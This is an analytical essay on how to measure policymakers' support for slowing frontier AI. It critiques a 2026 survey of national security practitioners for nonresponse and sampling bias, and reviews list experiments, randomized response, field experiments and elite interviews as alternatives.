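The survey also asked respondents to choose a position between developing AI quickly and developing it safely. The largest group, 38%, chose "balanced". Another 32% favored safety (20% leaned toward it and 12% strongly prioritized it), and 29% favored speed (27% leaned toward it and 2% strongly prioritized it).

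In the foreword, the institute's chief executive, Philip Reiner, and the retired general Jack Shanahan wrote that the experts' preferred balance was "already tilted toward caution". The gap between the safety and speed sides is three percentage points, or about three people if all 111 answered. If the respondents had been a random sample from a large population, the margin of error on that gap would have been about 15 points. A better argument for a tilt is that strong views were much more common on the safety side, but scoring the five answers from −2 for speed to +2 for safety gives an average of only about +0.13. Elsewhere in the same publication, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues more accurately describe the respondents as split on this question.

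### No reported question about a pause

None of the published results concerns a pause on AI development, a licensing regime or a ban on superintelligence. The publication doesn't reproduce the questionnaire, so the institute may have asked about a pause without reporting the answers, but there is no sign that it did.

Several results relate to slowing AI but don't measure support for it. Only 10% of respondents said developers should prioritize systems that are both general-purpose and highly autonomous, the combination that worries people most about superintelligence, but not prioritizing these systems is a much weaker position than wanting to stop them. About 61% wanted the United States to pursue arms control agreements for AI-enabled weapons, but an official could agree with that and still want frontier models built as fast as possible. The "red lines" that respondents backed, such as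 keeping AI out of decisions to use nuclear weapons, also restrict what governments do with AI, not how quickly companies develop it. In the written answers, one respondent favored redirecting resources toward arms control even if it meant losing some capability, while others stressed winning the competition.

"Lean toward safety" can't be placed on the ladder of policies either, because a respondent who chose it might have wanted a six-month pause or two more weeks of testing before each release.

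### What the missing answers could change

The results describe 111 people, and the natural next question is what all 350 would have answered. Let *r* be the response rate, *s* the share of respondents who hold some view, and *n* the share of nonrespondents who hold it. The true share among everyone invited is

*rs* + (1 − *r*)*n*

The survey measures the response rate, *r*, and the share of respondents who hold a view, *s*, but not how many nonrespondents hold it. The true share among everyone invited therefore lies between *rs*, if no nonrespondents hold the view, and *rs* + (1 − *r*), if all of them do. Of the 350 people invited, 111 responded (*r* = 0.317), and 32% of respondents gave the safety-leaning answer (*s* = 0.32), so the true share lies between 10% and 78%.

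This range is wide because it allows for absurd cases, such as all 239 people who didn't reply wanting safety first. It needs few assumptions, but one is that every respondent came from the 350 invited, which snowballing puts in doubt. If participants forwarded the link to colleagues whom the institute never counted, the real number invited was higher. With 500 people invited, the range would be 7% to 85%. The calculation also assumes that all 111 respondents answered the question and that everyone who didn't reply had a view that fits one of the options.

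Medians are even less reliable, because when more than half of the answers are missing, the missing answers could put the median anywhere. The respondents' median estimate of a 33% chance of losing control therefore doesn't narrow down what the median among the 350 could be.

A narrower estimate needs an assumption about who replies. Suppose people with a certain view were *k* times as likely to complete the survey as everyone else. The odds of the view among respondents are then *k* times the odds among those invited. This is the likelihood ratio again, with answering the survey as the act. Rearranged, it gives

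true share = *s* / (*s* + *k*(1 − *s*))

If safety-leaning people were twice as likely as others to respond, their true share would be 0.32 / (0.32 + 2 × 0.68), or about 19%. Response rates would then be roughly 53% for safety-leaning people and 27% for others, a gap that is easy to imagine in a survey about AI risk. The speed-leaning share would be about 35%, so the survey's tilt toward caution would become a clear tilt toward speed. The true safety-leaning share would be 14% if safety-leaning people were three times as likely to respond, and 48% if they were half as likely.

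Nobody knows *k*, but the formula can be used to calculate how large *k* would have to be to overturn a result. That number varies greatly from one result to another. The last column of the table gives the *k* at which a majority view falls to exactly half of those invited, except in the bottom row, where it gives the *k* at which the safety and speed camps are the same size.

| Result | Among respondents | Possible range among the 350 | *k* needed to overturn it |
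|---|---|---|---|
| Humans should make any decision to use nuclear weapons | 96% | 30–99% | 24 |
| At least a 10% chance that AI escapes human control within ten years | 87% | 28–96% | 7 |
| The US should seek arms control for AI-enabled weapons | 61% | 19–88% | 1.6 |
| Catastrophe risk is at or above own limit | 61% (of 56) | 10–94% | 1.5 |
| More people lean toward safety than toward speed | 32% against 29% | 10–78% against 9–77% | 1.1 |

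The nuclear result is secure, because it's hard to believe that people who want humans to control nuclear weapons were 24 times as likely as others to fill in the questionnaire. The result on losing control is also fairly secure for the people on the institute's list. The last two rows are the most relevant to slowing AI, but a small difference in willingness to respond would overturn either result.

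Some claims need no assumption about the nonrespondents. DiMolfetta's *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance* (2026) counts officials in its headline instead of giving a percentage of them, so the headline is true whatever the nonrespondents think. Giving a count is a good way to report a survey like this one.

All of these calculations apply only to the 350 people invited. The institute chose them from its own contacts and those people's contacts, so no formula can extend the results to the many thousands of others who work on American national security.

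### Why a low response rate doesn't prove bias

Nonresponse bias is the error caused by differences in views between those who answer a survey and those who do not. In the notation above, it equals (1 − *r*)(*s* − *n*). The response rate determines only the first factor. If respondents and nonrespondents hold the same views, the bias is zero at any response rate. A survey with a 60% response rate can be further from the truth than one with a 10% rate if its respondents and nonrespondents differ much more in their views.

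Some evidence suggests that legislators who answer a survey are often similar to those who do not. Vis and Stolwijk (2020), in *Conducting quantitative studies with the participation of political elites*, describe an experiment by Fisher and Herrick, who surveyed American state legislators by mail and over the internet. About 30% answered by mail and about 10% online, but both samples were representative of the legislators as a whole. In an older study, Groholt and Higley made an extra effort to raise their response rate and found that doing so made no difference to the outcome they were studying.

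This is only partly reassuring for a survey about AI. Researchers usually check whether a sample is representative by comparing things they can look up, such as party, gender or years in office, but not how much a legislator worries about losing control of AI. A questionnaire about AI risk might also attract people with one particular view more strongly than a general questionnaire about a legislator's job does.

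A survey with a low response rate can still support a strong conclusion. In 2016, Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes emailed a survey to the chief of staff and the legislative director, or the nearest equivalents, in every House and Senate office (*Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*, 2018). After two reminders, 101 aides from 91 offices had responded, a response rate of 9.6%. The aides estimated how many of their constituents supported various policies, and the researchers compared these guesses with estimates based on large polls. On background checks for gun sales, 91% of the aides guessed too low.

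Because 90% of the aides invited did not answer, the true share who underestimated support could be anything from 9% to 99%. But for the true share to be only half, aides who underestimated support would have to have been ten times as likely to respond as the others. They didn't know they were wrong, so they had no obvious reason to be more willing to respond. People who worry about AI, however, have a reason to be more willing to answer a survey about it. The congressional result is therefore more trustworthy than the national security survey's result on speed and safety, even though the congressional survey's response rate was less than a third as high.

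Aides told Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues that constituents' opinions weighed heavily in their advice, but the aides were poor judges of those opinions. An aide who reports that constituents don't care about AI risk may therefore be mistaken.

### What response rates are normal

In the studies that Vis and Stolwijk reviewed, response rates ranged from 10% for some mail and online surveys of American state legislators and members of Congress to 90% for a few studies of members of parliament. The highest rates came from projects such as the Dutch Parliamentary Study, which began in 1968 by interviewing all Dutch members of parliament about their attitudes and behavior. Participation also varies by country, with Belgian politicians much more willing to take part than Canadian or French ones.

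American officials are among the hardest to reach, and the people around Congress especially so.

| Group | When | Completed | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| US state legislators' offices, on AI | 2021–22 | 129 | 1.8% |
| Congressional staff, personal and committee | 2017–18 | 525 | Just over 4% |
| British local councillors, on general politics | Late 2024 | 1,757 | About 9% |
| Senior congressional staff | 2016 | 101 | 9.6% |
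| National security practitioners, on AI | 2026 | 111 | 32% |

The 4% figure comes from LegBranch's *Staff have the skills to assist Congress, but they need more resources* (2018), which describes a survey sent to more than 12,000 people. The Congressional Management Foundation, a nonprofit that studies how congressional offices work, gets response rates of around 15% in its own surveys. Rates are low partly because some congressional offices forbid staff to answer surveys. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues received emails explaining this, although some aides made an exception because the study was academic and confidential.

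The national security survey's 32% response rate is higher than the figures above, but it isn't comparable with them. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues wrote to the whole population they wanted to describe, so people selected themselves only by choosing whether to reply. The institute wrote to people in its own networks, who were more likely to say yes. Researchers can raise the response rate by inviting friendlier people, but this makes the sample less representative.

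### What weighting can and cannot repair

Researchers often correct a lopsided sample by weighting it, counting some respondents more than others so that the sample matches the population on known characteristics. In the congressional survey, for example, Democratic offices supplied 54% of the respondents but employed only 43% of senior staff. Counting each respondent from a Democratic office as about 0.8 of a person and each of the others as about 1.2 would correct this imbalance.

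Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60% of the Democratic respondents in that sample and 30% of the Republicans favored a pause on AI. The unweighted total would be 46%, and weighting by party would lower it to 43%. Now suppose that in both parties, supporters of a pause had been twice as likely to respond as opponents. The true share among all senior staff would be 28%. Weighting would have removed about 3 points of an 18-point error, because it corrects the sample's party balance but not the excess of supporters within each party.

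Weighting corrects for nonresponse to the extent that the known characteristics of those invited explain both who answers and what they think. Party explains a good deal of what officials think about taxes but much less of how worried they are about AI, so weighting by party would do little to correct a survey of those worries.

Weighting also requires a population with known characteristics. Legislatures meet this requirement because every member's party, age and district are public. Nobody has a list of all "national security practitioners", so Tkeshelashvili and colleagues had nothing to weight their sample to and reported unweighted percentages. They could still have compared the 111 respondents with the others on the invitation list by department, seniority and whether they were still in government. Their publication describes the respondents in detail but doesn't make that comparison.

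A more ambitious correction is a selection model, which estimates the decision to answer and the answer itself together. It works best when some factor affects whether people reply but not their views. The institute could have created such a factor by randomly offering some invitees $50 and others $250. If more people had replied at $250 and a smaller share of them had leaned toward safety, that would have suggested that reluctant respondents cared less about safety. Comparing early replies with late ones is a cheaper version of the same test, but it would be hard to interpret here. Anthropic launched a new model, Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June, so late respondents had also seen different news.

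### Getting more officials to answer

Published advice on this mostly comes from researchers describing their own projects, as Walgrave and Joly did in 2018. There are a few broader reviews. In *The State of Surveying Legislators* (2003), Maestas, Neeley and Richardson examined 73 articles published between 1975 and 2000 to see how researchers surveyed state legislators. Stefanie Bailer published an overview of the larger survey projects in 2014. Vis and Stolwijk draw on both reviews and also assembled response rates from 342 surveys of politicians in 58 countries.

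The reviews agree most clearly that face-to-face interviews get more answers than forms. Some projects have rescued failing surveys with phone calls and visits. But an official who answers a person may give the answer that will look good to that person (social desirability bias). Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge this about their 16 interviews but think it is unlikely to have affected the overall results. Their view is reasonable for the 96% who wanted humans to control nuclear weapons. It is less convincing for the question of speed against safety, where the gap would have disappeared if two interviewees had changed sides.

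The evidence for paying respondents is weaker. Vis and Stolwijk describe a 1979 study in which Kenneth Godwin sent a long questionnaire to almost 300 experts in 60 countries. Payment raised the response rate slightly, but the effect was not statistically significant, and $50 worked no better than $25. Maestas and colleagues thought payment was often inappropriate for political elites and suggested promising them a practical report on the findings instead. Researchers could also donate the money to a charity the respondent chooses. A payment like the institute's $150 may appeal more to former officials than to serving ones, some of whom may not be allowed to accept it.

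### The sponsor and the sample

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, supported the national security survey and was a partner in the project. In October 2025 it had published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely. If the survey invitation named the institute, officials who consider it alarmist might have ignored the invitation. It is unclear from the published account of the method whether the institute was named.

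The recruiting networks probably had a larger effect than the funder. The think tank works on AI risk, so its contacts include many people who do the same, and those people tend to recommend colleagues they agree with. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues admit that their sample probably contains too many people who see AI as an important issue. Some of those people may want to go faster, for example because they think AI will decide the contest with China. The sample most likely overstates concern about catastrophe, although some respondents rejected the whole idea of planning around human-level AI and suspected companies of using the idea to attract investment.

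In their foreword, Reiner and Shanahan offered a different defense, describing the hundred-odd experts as a sample size designed to avoid too much bias in either direction. A larger sample reduces random error, which comes from happening to pick one person and not another, but it doesn't reduce bias from who chooses to respond. If worried people are twice as likely to respond, they will be just as overrepresented among 10,000 respondents as among 100, and the result from the larger sample will look more precise.

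A sponsor can also influence which questions a survey contains, as Appraise probably did with its poll of British MPs. The national security survey has many questions about catastrophe and loss of control, as one might expect from its funder, the Future of Life Institute. But the institute also supports a prohibition on superintelligence, and the published results contain no question about that, though it was the obvious one to include if the institute had wanted a headline in favor of its own policy.

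The sponsor's influence is easier to see in how people described the results afterward. In the press release, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute called the survey a "wake up call". According to the release, 93% of the respondents to the cybersecurity questions favored mandatory regulations. The 42 respondents had chosen among several approaches, and only 26% picked the one Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe as mandatory federal requirements across all sectors. The rest of the 93% preferred sector-specific standards or a mixture of the two, though some of them may have had binding rules in mind.

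Journalists who rely on a press release tend to repeat its omissions. Cybersecurity Dive called the survey a "high-quality snapshot" and gave the number of respondents, but not how many people the institute had invited or how it had found them. Readers could not tell from the article that the 111 respondents were volunteers from a think tank's contact list.

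## Can a study be designed so that officials gain nothing by posturing?

An official who completes a survey may still give the answer that suits their party or career. A promise of anonymity helps only if the official believes it. Survey researchers have therefore developed designs that let them estimate a group's opinion without revealing any one respondent's view to anyone, including the researcher.

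No published study seems to have used such a design to measure officials' support for restraint. None seems to have used a conjoint design either, in which respondents choose between proposals whose features vary at random. One likely reason is that hiding individual answers requires far more respondents than surveys of officials usually get.

### List experiments

Aronow, Coppock and colleagues (2013), in *Combining List Experiment and Direct Question Estimates of Sensitive Behavior Prevalence*, trace the list experiment to Miller in 1984. Researchers have since used it to study racial prejudice, drug use, vote buying and support for NATO-led forces among Pashtun respondents. A version about AI could work like this:

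1. The researchers write three statements that have nothing to do with AI, such as "The clocks should stay on summer time all year".
2. They divide the officials into two groups at random. One group sees the three statements. The other sees the same three and "The government should pause development of the most advanced AI models".
3. Each official reports only the number of statements they agree with.
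4. The researchers subtract one group's average from the other's:

estimated share who support a pause = average count with the pause statement − average count without it

If officials whose list includes the pause statement agree with 1.7 statements on average, and those whose list omits it agree with 1.4, the estimate is that 30% agree with the pause statement. The lists were assigned at random, so both groups should agree with the ordinary statements about equally often, and the difference comes from the pause statement. An official who reports "two" does not reveal whether the pause statement is one of them.

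The estimate is correct only if supporters of a pause include that statement in their count and adding it doesn't change how people respond to the other three. Either assumption could fail with officials. A legislator who sees a pause on AI listed next to a statement about clocks may guess the purpose of the list and report a low number to be safe. *Eliciting Information from Sensitive Survey Questions* (2020) shows that subtracting the averages generally gives a biased estimate when respondents misreport.

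The protection also fails for anyone who agrees with all four statements, since reporting "four" discloses support for a pause. This isn't rare. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) used two lists, and about 5% of the people who saw only the ordinary items on a list gave the highest possible count. Researchers can reduce the problem by including conflicting statements, such as one for higher defense spending and one for lower, because few people will agree with both.

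Even a perfect list experiment removes only the personal reward for posturing. An official may still foresee a headline such as "Four in ten Republicans secretly back an AI pause" and misreport their count to influence it. In a sample of 111, an official who adds one to their count moves the estimate by almost two percentage points, about twice as much as changing one answer to a direct question would.

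### The price in precision

Suppose the 111 people in the national security survey had taken part in a list experiment, with half of them seeing the pause statement. Suppose also that the counts had a standard deviation of 1, meaning that they typically differed from the average by about one statement. The 95% margin of error would be

1.96 × √(1/55.5 + 1/55.5) ≈ 0.37, or ±37 percentage points

For a direct question that divided the respondents evenly, it would be

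1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 111) ≈ 0.09, or ±9 percentage points

A list estimate of 40% would therefore be compatible with a true share anywhere from 3% to 77%. Reducing the margin to ±9 points would take 16 times as many respondents, or almost 1,800. The table shows the same calculation for other surveys of officials, assuming each is a random sample.

| Respondents | Number | Margin, direct question | Margin, list experiment |
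|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio legislators | 40 | ±15 | ±62 |
| British MPs | 108 | ±9 | ±38 |
| US state legislators' offices | 129 | ±9 | ±35 |
| US local officials, 2023 | 504 | ±4 | ±17 |
| Federal policymakers and senior staff (Penta Group) | 2,060 | ±2 | ±9 |

Researchers who study a legislature can't solve this by surveying more legislators. If all 535 members of Congress answered a direct question, there would be no sampling error, but a list experiment with all 535 would still have a margin of error of about ±17 points, because only a randomly chosen half would see the pause statement. For a group of 220, roughly one party's members in the House, the margin would be ±26 points, and it would be wider still for the difference between the parties.

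The method is worth using only if direct answers are badly wrong. With 111 respondents, the direct question has the smaller typical error (measured by mean squared error) unless posturing shifts its result by more than about 18 points. With 504 respondents, the threshold is about 9 points. An official who fills in an anonymous online form may have little reason to posture, so the method would be more useful when someone hears the answers, as in the 16 interviews of the national security survey.

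A double list experiment recovers some of the lost precision. Every respondent gets two lists, one of which, chosen at random, includes the sensitive statement, so each person contributes to both sides of the comparison. *Understanding Labor Market Discrimination Against Transgender People* (2022) used this design to study views about transgender people at work. With 111 respondents, a double list would reduce the margin from ±37 to ±26 points if the counts on the two lists were unrelated, and to ±19 if people who agreed with many statements on one list tended to do so on the other (a correlation of 0.5).

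Small samples also make it hard to check whether the method worked. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* tested whether the order of the lists mattered and estimated an effect of 6.7 points, with a confidence interval from −3.6 to 17.2. The effect wasn't statistically significant, but the interval is too wide to rule out a large one.

### Adding a direct question

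Aronow and colleagues found another way to gain precision, which is to ask everyone the direct question as well. Anyone who openly admits to the sensitive view counts as holding it, and the list is needed only for the people who deny it:

estimated share = *d* + (1 − *d*) × *L*

Here *d* is the share who say yes to the direct question, and *L* is the list estimate among those who say no. If 30% of officials openly supported a pause and the list estimate for the rest was 20%, total support would be 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.20, or 44%. With 111 respondents and the same spread in the counts, the margin of error would be about ±32 points instead of ±37.

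This estimator assumes that nobody falsely says yes. That assumption is reasonable for drug use, but officials can posture in either direction on AI. A Republican who contradicts the president by supporting a pause probably means it, but a legislator whose voters have just read that AI could kill everyone might say yes without meaning it. Aronow and colleagues show that false yes answers make the combined estimate too high.

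They also propose a useful test. Among people who say yes to the direct question, adding the sensitive statement should raise the average count by 1, because all of them should agree with it. If it rose by only 0.7 among officials who claimed to support a pause, perhaps 30% of them didn't mean it. But the test is meant to check the method's assumptions, so a shortfall could have other causes, such as officials hiding their support on the list. If 33 of 111 officials said yes, the margin of error would also be ±68 points.

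### Randomized response

The statistician Stanley Warner introduced randomized response in 1965. In one common version, each official privately rolls a die. Officials who roll a one say "yes" and those who roll a six say "no", whatever they think. The rest answer truthfully. A "yes" could then come from a supporter of a pause or from someone who rolled a one.

The researchers know how often the die forces an answer, so they can correct for it:

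estimated share = (*y* − *a*) / *t*

In this formula, *y* is the share who said yes, *a* is the probability of a forced yes (1/6), and *t* is the probability of having to answer truthfully (4/6). If 40% say yes, the estimate is (0.40 − 0.167) / 0.667, or 35%.

With 111 respondents, the margin is about ±14 points, much smaller than a list experiment's, but respondents get weaker protection. A supporter of a pause says yes with a probability of 5/6 and an opponent with a probability of 1/6, so a supporter is five times as likely to say yes. If 30% of officials support a pause, anyone who learned that an official had said yes could infer a 68% chance that he supports it. The researchers could instead force a yes on a roll of one or two and a no on a five or six. That would lower the ratio to two and the chance to 46%, but double the margin to ±28 points.

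Randomized response also relies on officials to follow an instruction that may feel dangerous. An official who opposes a pause but rolls a one has to say "yes" to it, and may refuse. If half of the officials who rolled a one said "no" anyway, the estimate would be 12.5 points too low.

### Changing the named backer

An endorsement experiment varies the named backer of a proposal. All the officials might rate a bill to let the government block unsafe AI models, but only half would be told that President Trump backs it. The effect of the endorsement is the difference in support between the two halves. No official has to express an opinion of Trump, so the design is useful for measuring attitudes to people and groups that respondents would rather not discuss. With 111 respondents, the margin of error on the difference would be about ±19 points.

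This design does not estimate how many officials sincerely support the bill. If Republican support rose by 30 points when the question named Trump, some of the additional supporters might be following the party line, while others might reasonably infer from his backing that the bill would be easy on companies. If support hardly changed, that would suggest officials were judging the proposal itself. The test works best with an unfamiliar proposal, because many members of Congress will already associate a ban on superintelligence, for example, with Sanders, whatever name the question gives.

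### Spanish mayors and a coin toss

List experiments and randomized response rely on politicians being honest once nobody can catch them lying. A 2020 study of 816 Spanish mayors by Janezic and Gallego gives some reason to doubt this. Early in a survey, the mayors said how interested they were in receiving a detailed report of its results. At the end, each mayor flipped a coin and said how it had landed. Only those who said heads would get the report.

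The researchers couldn't tell whether any particular mayor had lied, but they knew that about half of the coins should have landed heads. If a share *h* of the mayors say heads, and nobody who flipped heads says tails to avoid the report, then an estimated (*h* − 0.5) / 0.5 of the mayors who flipped tails lied. For example, if 60% had said heads, about one in five of the mayors who flipped tails would have lied. Among 816 honest mayors, the number of heads would fall between about 380 and 436 in 95% of cases.

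Janezic and Gallego found that a large and statistically significant proportion of the mayors had lied. Members of the two major parties lied significantly more than other mayors, and women and men lied equally often. If members of some parties are less candid, that could partly explain a difference between parties in a survey about AI.

The reward was only a report, and many politicians have far more to gain from misrepresenting their views on policy. But a lie about a coin is minor, and a mayor who tells one may be honest about more serious matters. The study also doesn't show that politicians are less honest than other people. *Preferences for Truth-telling*, which combined 90 experiments from economics, psychology and sociology, found that people lie "surprisingly little", mainly because they want to be honest and to be seen as honest. The rewards in those experiments differed from the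 mayors' reward, so the results are hard to compare.

The mayors' behavior is most worrying for randomized response, which relies on politicians to follow a chance result that nobody else can see, even when ignoring it would suit them. A list experiment is less exposed to this problem because politicians win no personal prize for reporting a particular number. But secrecy alone evidently didn't make all of the mayors honest, and it also let them lie without being caught.

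The evidence is weak for the study's best-known finding, that mayors who told the truth were less likely to be re-elected. Among the 627 mayors who ran again, those who reported heads were re-elected about 6 percentage points more often, with a standard error of 4 points, so the difference could easily be chance. Many of the mayors who reported heads were also telling the truth, because they had flipped heads.

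### Emails to every state legislator

Researchers can also observe what officials do when they have little reason to think about an audience. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with a nonpartisan AI think tank to email about 7,300 state legislators, nearly all of those in office. Each legislator received one of six messages at random, containing information about AI and an invitation to a webinar that December.

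The messages combined three kinds of content with two ways of framing AI. Some told a story, such as that of Robert Williams, who was wrongfully arrested after a facial recognition error. Others offered expert information with a fact sheet, and the control messages only described the think tank. The framing emphasized either economic and technological competition or AI's social and ethical effects. The researchers then recorded whether each legislator's office clicked on the links, registered for the webinar or attended it.

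The published article, *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting*, reports that expert information increased engagement by 28% and stories increased it by 34%, compared with the control messages. Schiff and Schiff concluded that stories were at least as effective as expertise. The percentages are relative increases, so if 10% of the control group had engaged, 12.8% of those sent expert information and 13.4% of those sent stories would have done so.

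Legislators in both parties engaged as much with the economic framing as with the ethical one. Engagement was higher in legislatures with more staff and resources, and in states that had not yet passed laws on AI.

This design collects data even from legislators who ignore the email. By contrast, only 129 offices answered the follow-up questionnaire that Jacobson and colleagues reported. Legislators also gain little by posturing with a click, because voters and party leaders will not hear about it.

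But people can click out of interest without agreeing with the message. A legislator who fears AI, one who wants to protect AI companies from regulation, and a staff member whose boss has no opinion yet all have reasons to attend a webinar on AI policy. The two framings don't correspond to speeding AI up and slowing it down, and none of the reported messages proposed restraint. A legislator who clicked on a story about competition with China may have come away wanting AI built faster. Legislators who support a pause are probably about as likely to click as those who don't.

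Researchers could get closer to such a design by offering some legislators a briefing on how to enforce a pause and others a briefing on how to speed up AI development. A difference in clicks would show which subject attracted more interest, but not which policy legislators supported, because opponents of a pause would also have a reason to read about it.

### Experiments that measure support

Some experiments with state legislators have measured support for policies instead of clicks. Niederdeppe, Roh and Dreisbach (2015) tested how stories about food deserts, areas with little access to healthy food, affected support for health-related policies among nearly 500 legislators in 49 states. Researchers can therefore get answers from that many legislators, though a list experiment with 500 would still have a margin of about ±18 points. A message that attracts attention may not win support. Winett,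 Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021, *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire*) found that stories can undermine state legislators' support for childcare policies.

In the Niskanen Center's *policymakers follow informed expertise*, Adam Zelizer describes a way to learn more from fewer legislators. Working for a caucus in a Southern state legislature, he prepared briefings on 16 real bills and briefed each of about 75 legislators on four of them, chosen at random. That produced about 300 briefed cases and 900 unbriefed ones for comparison, although cases from the same legislator are not fully independent. Legislators face the same voters and party leaders on both sets of bills, so if they take different positions on the bills they were briefed on, the information must affect their positions. The same design could test whether learning about the risks of frontier AI changes a legislator's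 position on a bill to restrain it. Some legislators might still change position to please the caucus that arranged the briefing.

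## What do interviews and private conversations add?

Interviews with ten officials can be useful, whereas a list experiment needs hundreds. In a 45-minute interview, an official can explain why she would oppose a pause on AI, what might change her mind and what she thinks her colleagues believe. But ten interviews can't show how common her view is.

### How an elite interview study works

Researchers first choose people who cover the range of positions they want to understand. A study of Congress and frontier AI might include members and staff from both parties, on and off the committees that handle technology, and some who have never mentioned AI. That last group could best explain why many officials aren't worried, but it has the least reason to agree to an interview. Many researchers therefore rely on introductions. *Regulating Reality* (2025), a study of AI-generated media, recruited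 ten policymakers by snowball sampling, six in North America and four in Europe.

The researcher and the official agree on how the official's remarks may be used. On the record, the researcher may quote the official by name. On background, the researcher may quote the remarks but identify the official only by a description, such as "a Republican committee aide". Off the record usually means that the researcher won't publish the remarks. An official speaking on the record has the same audiences as one giving a speech, so confidential interviews are usually better for learning what officials believe.

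*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) used a typical interview procedure, although its interviewees were AI researchers rather than officials. The interviewers explained the study's purpose and how they would protect anonymity, obtained verbal consent, and recorded and transcribed conversations of 40 to 60 minutes. They listed interviewees only by type of employer and job. Legislators are harder to anonymize because their party, state and committee are often enough to identify them.

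Most such interviews are semi-structured, which means that the interviewer covers a fixed set of topics but can change the order and ask follow-up questions. The order matters when studying attitudes toward slowing AI, because an interviewer who opens with human extinction signals to the official which answer would be interesting. It is better to ask first what, if anything, worries the official about AI, and to note whether loss of control comes up unprompted. The interviewer can then go through the policies from least to most restrictive and ask what would have to happen before the official supported the next one.

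Afterward, researchers code the transcripts by labeling each passage with the idea it expresses, using written definitions. Two people often code the same passages separately to check that the definitions are clear. Suppose each of them labels 4 of 40 passages as supporting restraint, but only two of those passages are the same. They agree on 36 of the 40, or 90%, mainly because both left the same 34 passages unlabeled. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

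κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so kappa is 0.08 / 0.18, or 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. These coders probably need a clearer definition of restraint.

Researchers often stop interviewing at saturation, the point where new interviews no longer produce new themes. The chance that a reason held by a share *p* of officials comes up at least once in *n* interviews is

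1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If interviewees are a random sample of officials and everyone who holds a reason mentions it, ten interviews have an 89% chance of turning up a reason held by 20% of officials, but only a 40% chance of turning up one held by 5%. Raising that 40% to 95% would take 59 interviews. A snowball sample, in which interviewees refer colleagues, can also stop producing new reasons too early if those colleagues think alike.

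### Why interviews can't give percentages

If six of ten randomly chosen interviewees supported a power to block unsafe models, the 95% confidence interval for support would run from about 26% to 88%, and researchers usually don't choose interviewees at random. Semi-structured interviews also don't put the same questions to everyone, so when four of ten officials bring up China, the other six may not have thought of it. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks that included six interviews, states that these interviews do not establish prevalence.

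Interviews are better for finding out what lies behind an answer. Leticia García Martínez briefs British politicians for ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence. Her conversations are not research interviews, but the objections that García Martínez (2025) describes in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* show how much a survey answer can hide:

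- One parliamentarian thought that a company's board would stop it from developing an AI system with unacceptable risks.
- Some suspected that technology executives exaggerate the danger to attract investment.
- Others asked how anyone could manage something as powerful as AI when governments had failed to get videos of suicides off the internet.

A questionnaire might record all of these people as not supporting a pause, even though the first parliamentarian trusts AI companies, the second group distrusts them, and the third may be very worried but see no remedy. Evidence that boards fail to prevent harm might change the first parliamentarian's mind but would make no difference to the others.

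Officials can also describe what they think colleagues would do, and these expectations affect whether they speak up themselves. When ControlAI first showed its campaign statement to several staffers and MPs, they all predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". By February 2026, more than 100 parliamentarians had supported the statement, according to García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. The prediction was wrong, but it is good evidence that the staffers and MPs thought signing would look risky.

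### Who is asking, and what the official can gain

| Who asks | What the official may gain | Main weakness as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Academic or think tank | Influence on a report, and little else if the interview is confidential | Few interviewees, often from the researchers' own contacts |
| Advocate | Information, goodwill and a pleasant end to the meeting | The advocate is trying to change the official's view and reports on their own success |
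| Journalist | Publicity if named, or influence on a story without responsibility if unnamed | The journalist chooses whom to ask and what to print |

Officials have the least to gain from academics, so confidential academic interviews should be the best of the three for learning what officials sincerely believe. But there seems to be no published study from 2025 or 2026 in which researchers interviewed a defined group of legislators about slowing frontier AI. *Regulating Reality* includes interviews with ten policymakers, but they are about synthetic media. *Regulating AI* (2026) examines what American state policymakers prioritize by analyzing the published reports of state AI committees. Such reports contain what committee members could agree to publish, and may leave out what they fear most.

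In September 2025, the Federation of American Scientists brought about 80 people, including Representatives Bill Foster and Ted Lieu, to the US Capitol to discuss artificial general intelligence. They met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. According to the federation's *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), participants broadly agreed that advanced AI could pose significant risks to the economy, national security and global stability. The six policy options in its summary include independent testing, emergency planning and a government office to coordinate the response, but none would pause or cap development.

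This event is hard to use as evidence about officials because it was held under the Chatham House Rule. The participants came from government, universities, industry and civil society, and a reader can't tell whether a warning about losing control came from a legislator or a think-tank analyst. The organizers also drew up the policy options themselves, partly from their own later analysis, and state that participants did not necessarily endorse them. The Future of Life Institute funded both this event and the national security survey.

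On-the-record interviews identify who is speaking, but policymakers may tailor their answers to the people who will hear them. The Council on Criminal Justice's *State Legislators Share Insights on Local AI Regulation* presents interviews with four legislators, from Texas, Illinois, Connecticut and Alaska, who each knew that constituents and colleagues could watch.

### What advocates learn from briefings

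Advocates have had far more private conversations with officials about AI risk than appear in published academic research. Between September 2024 and February 2026, García Martínez held more than 150 meetings with British parliamentarians and their teams. Of these, 140 were first briefings: 126 with parliamentarians and 14 with staff alone. Members of the House of Commons made up 42% of the sample, members of the House of Lords 35%, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures 22%.

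García Martínez had expected large differences between parties but didn't generally find them. What a meeting was like depended more on the politician's background, such as training in computer science or earlier work on environmental problems. This fits the surveys, in which the parties' worries were more alike than their policies. But she met only people who had agreed to talk to her, so she can't compare the parties as a survey could.

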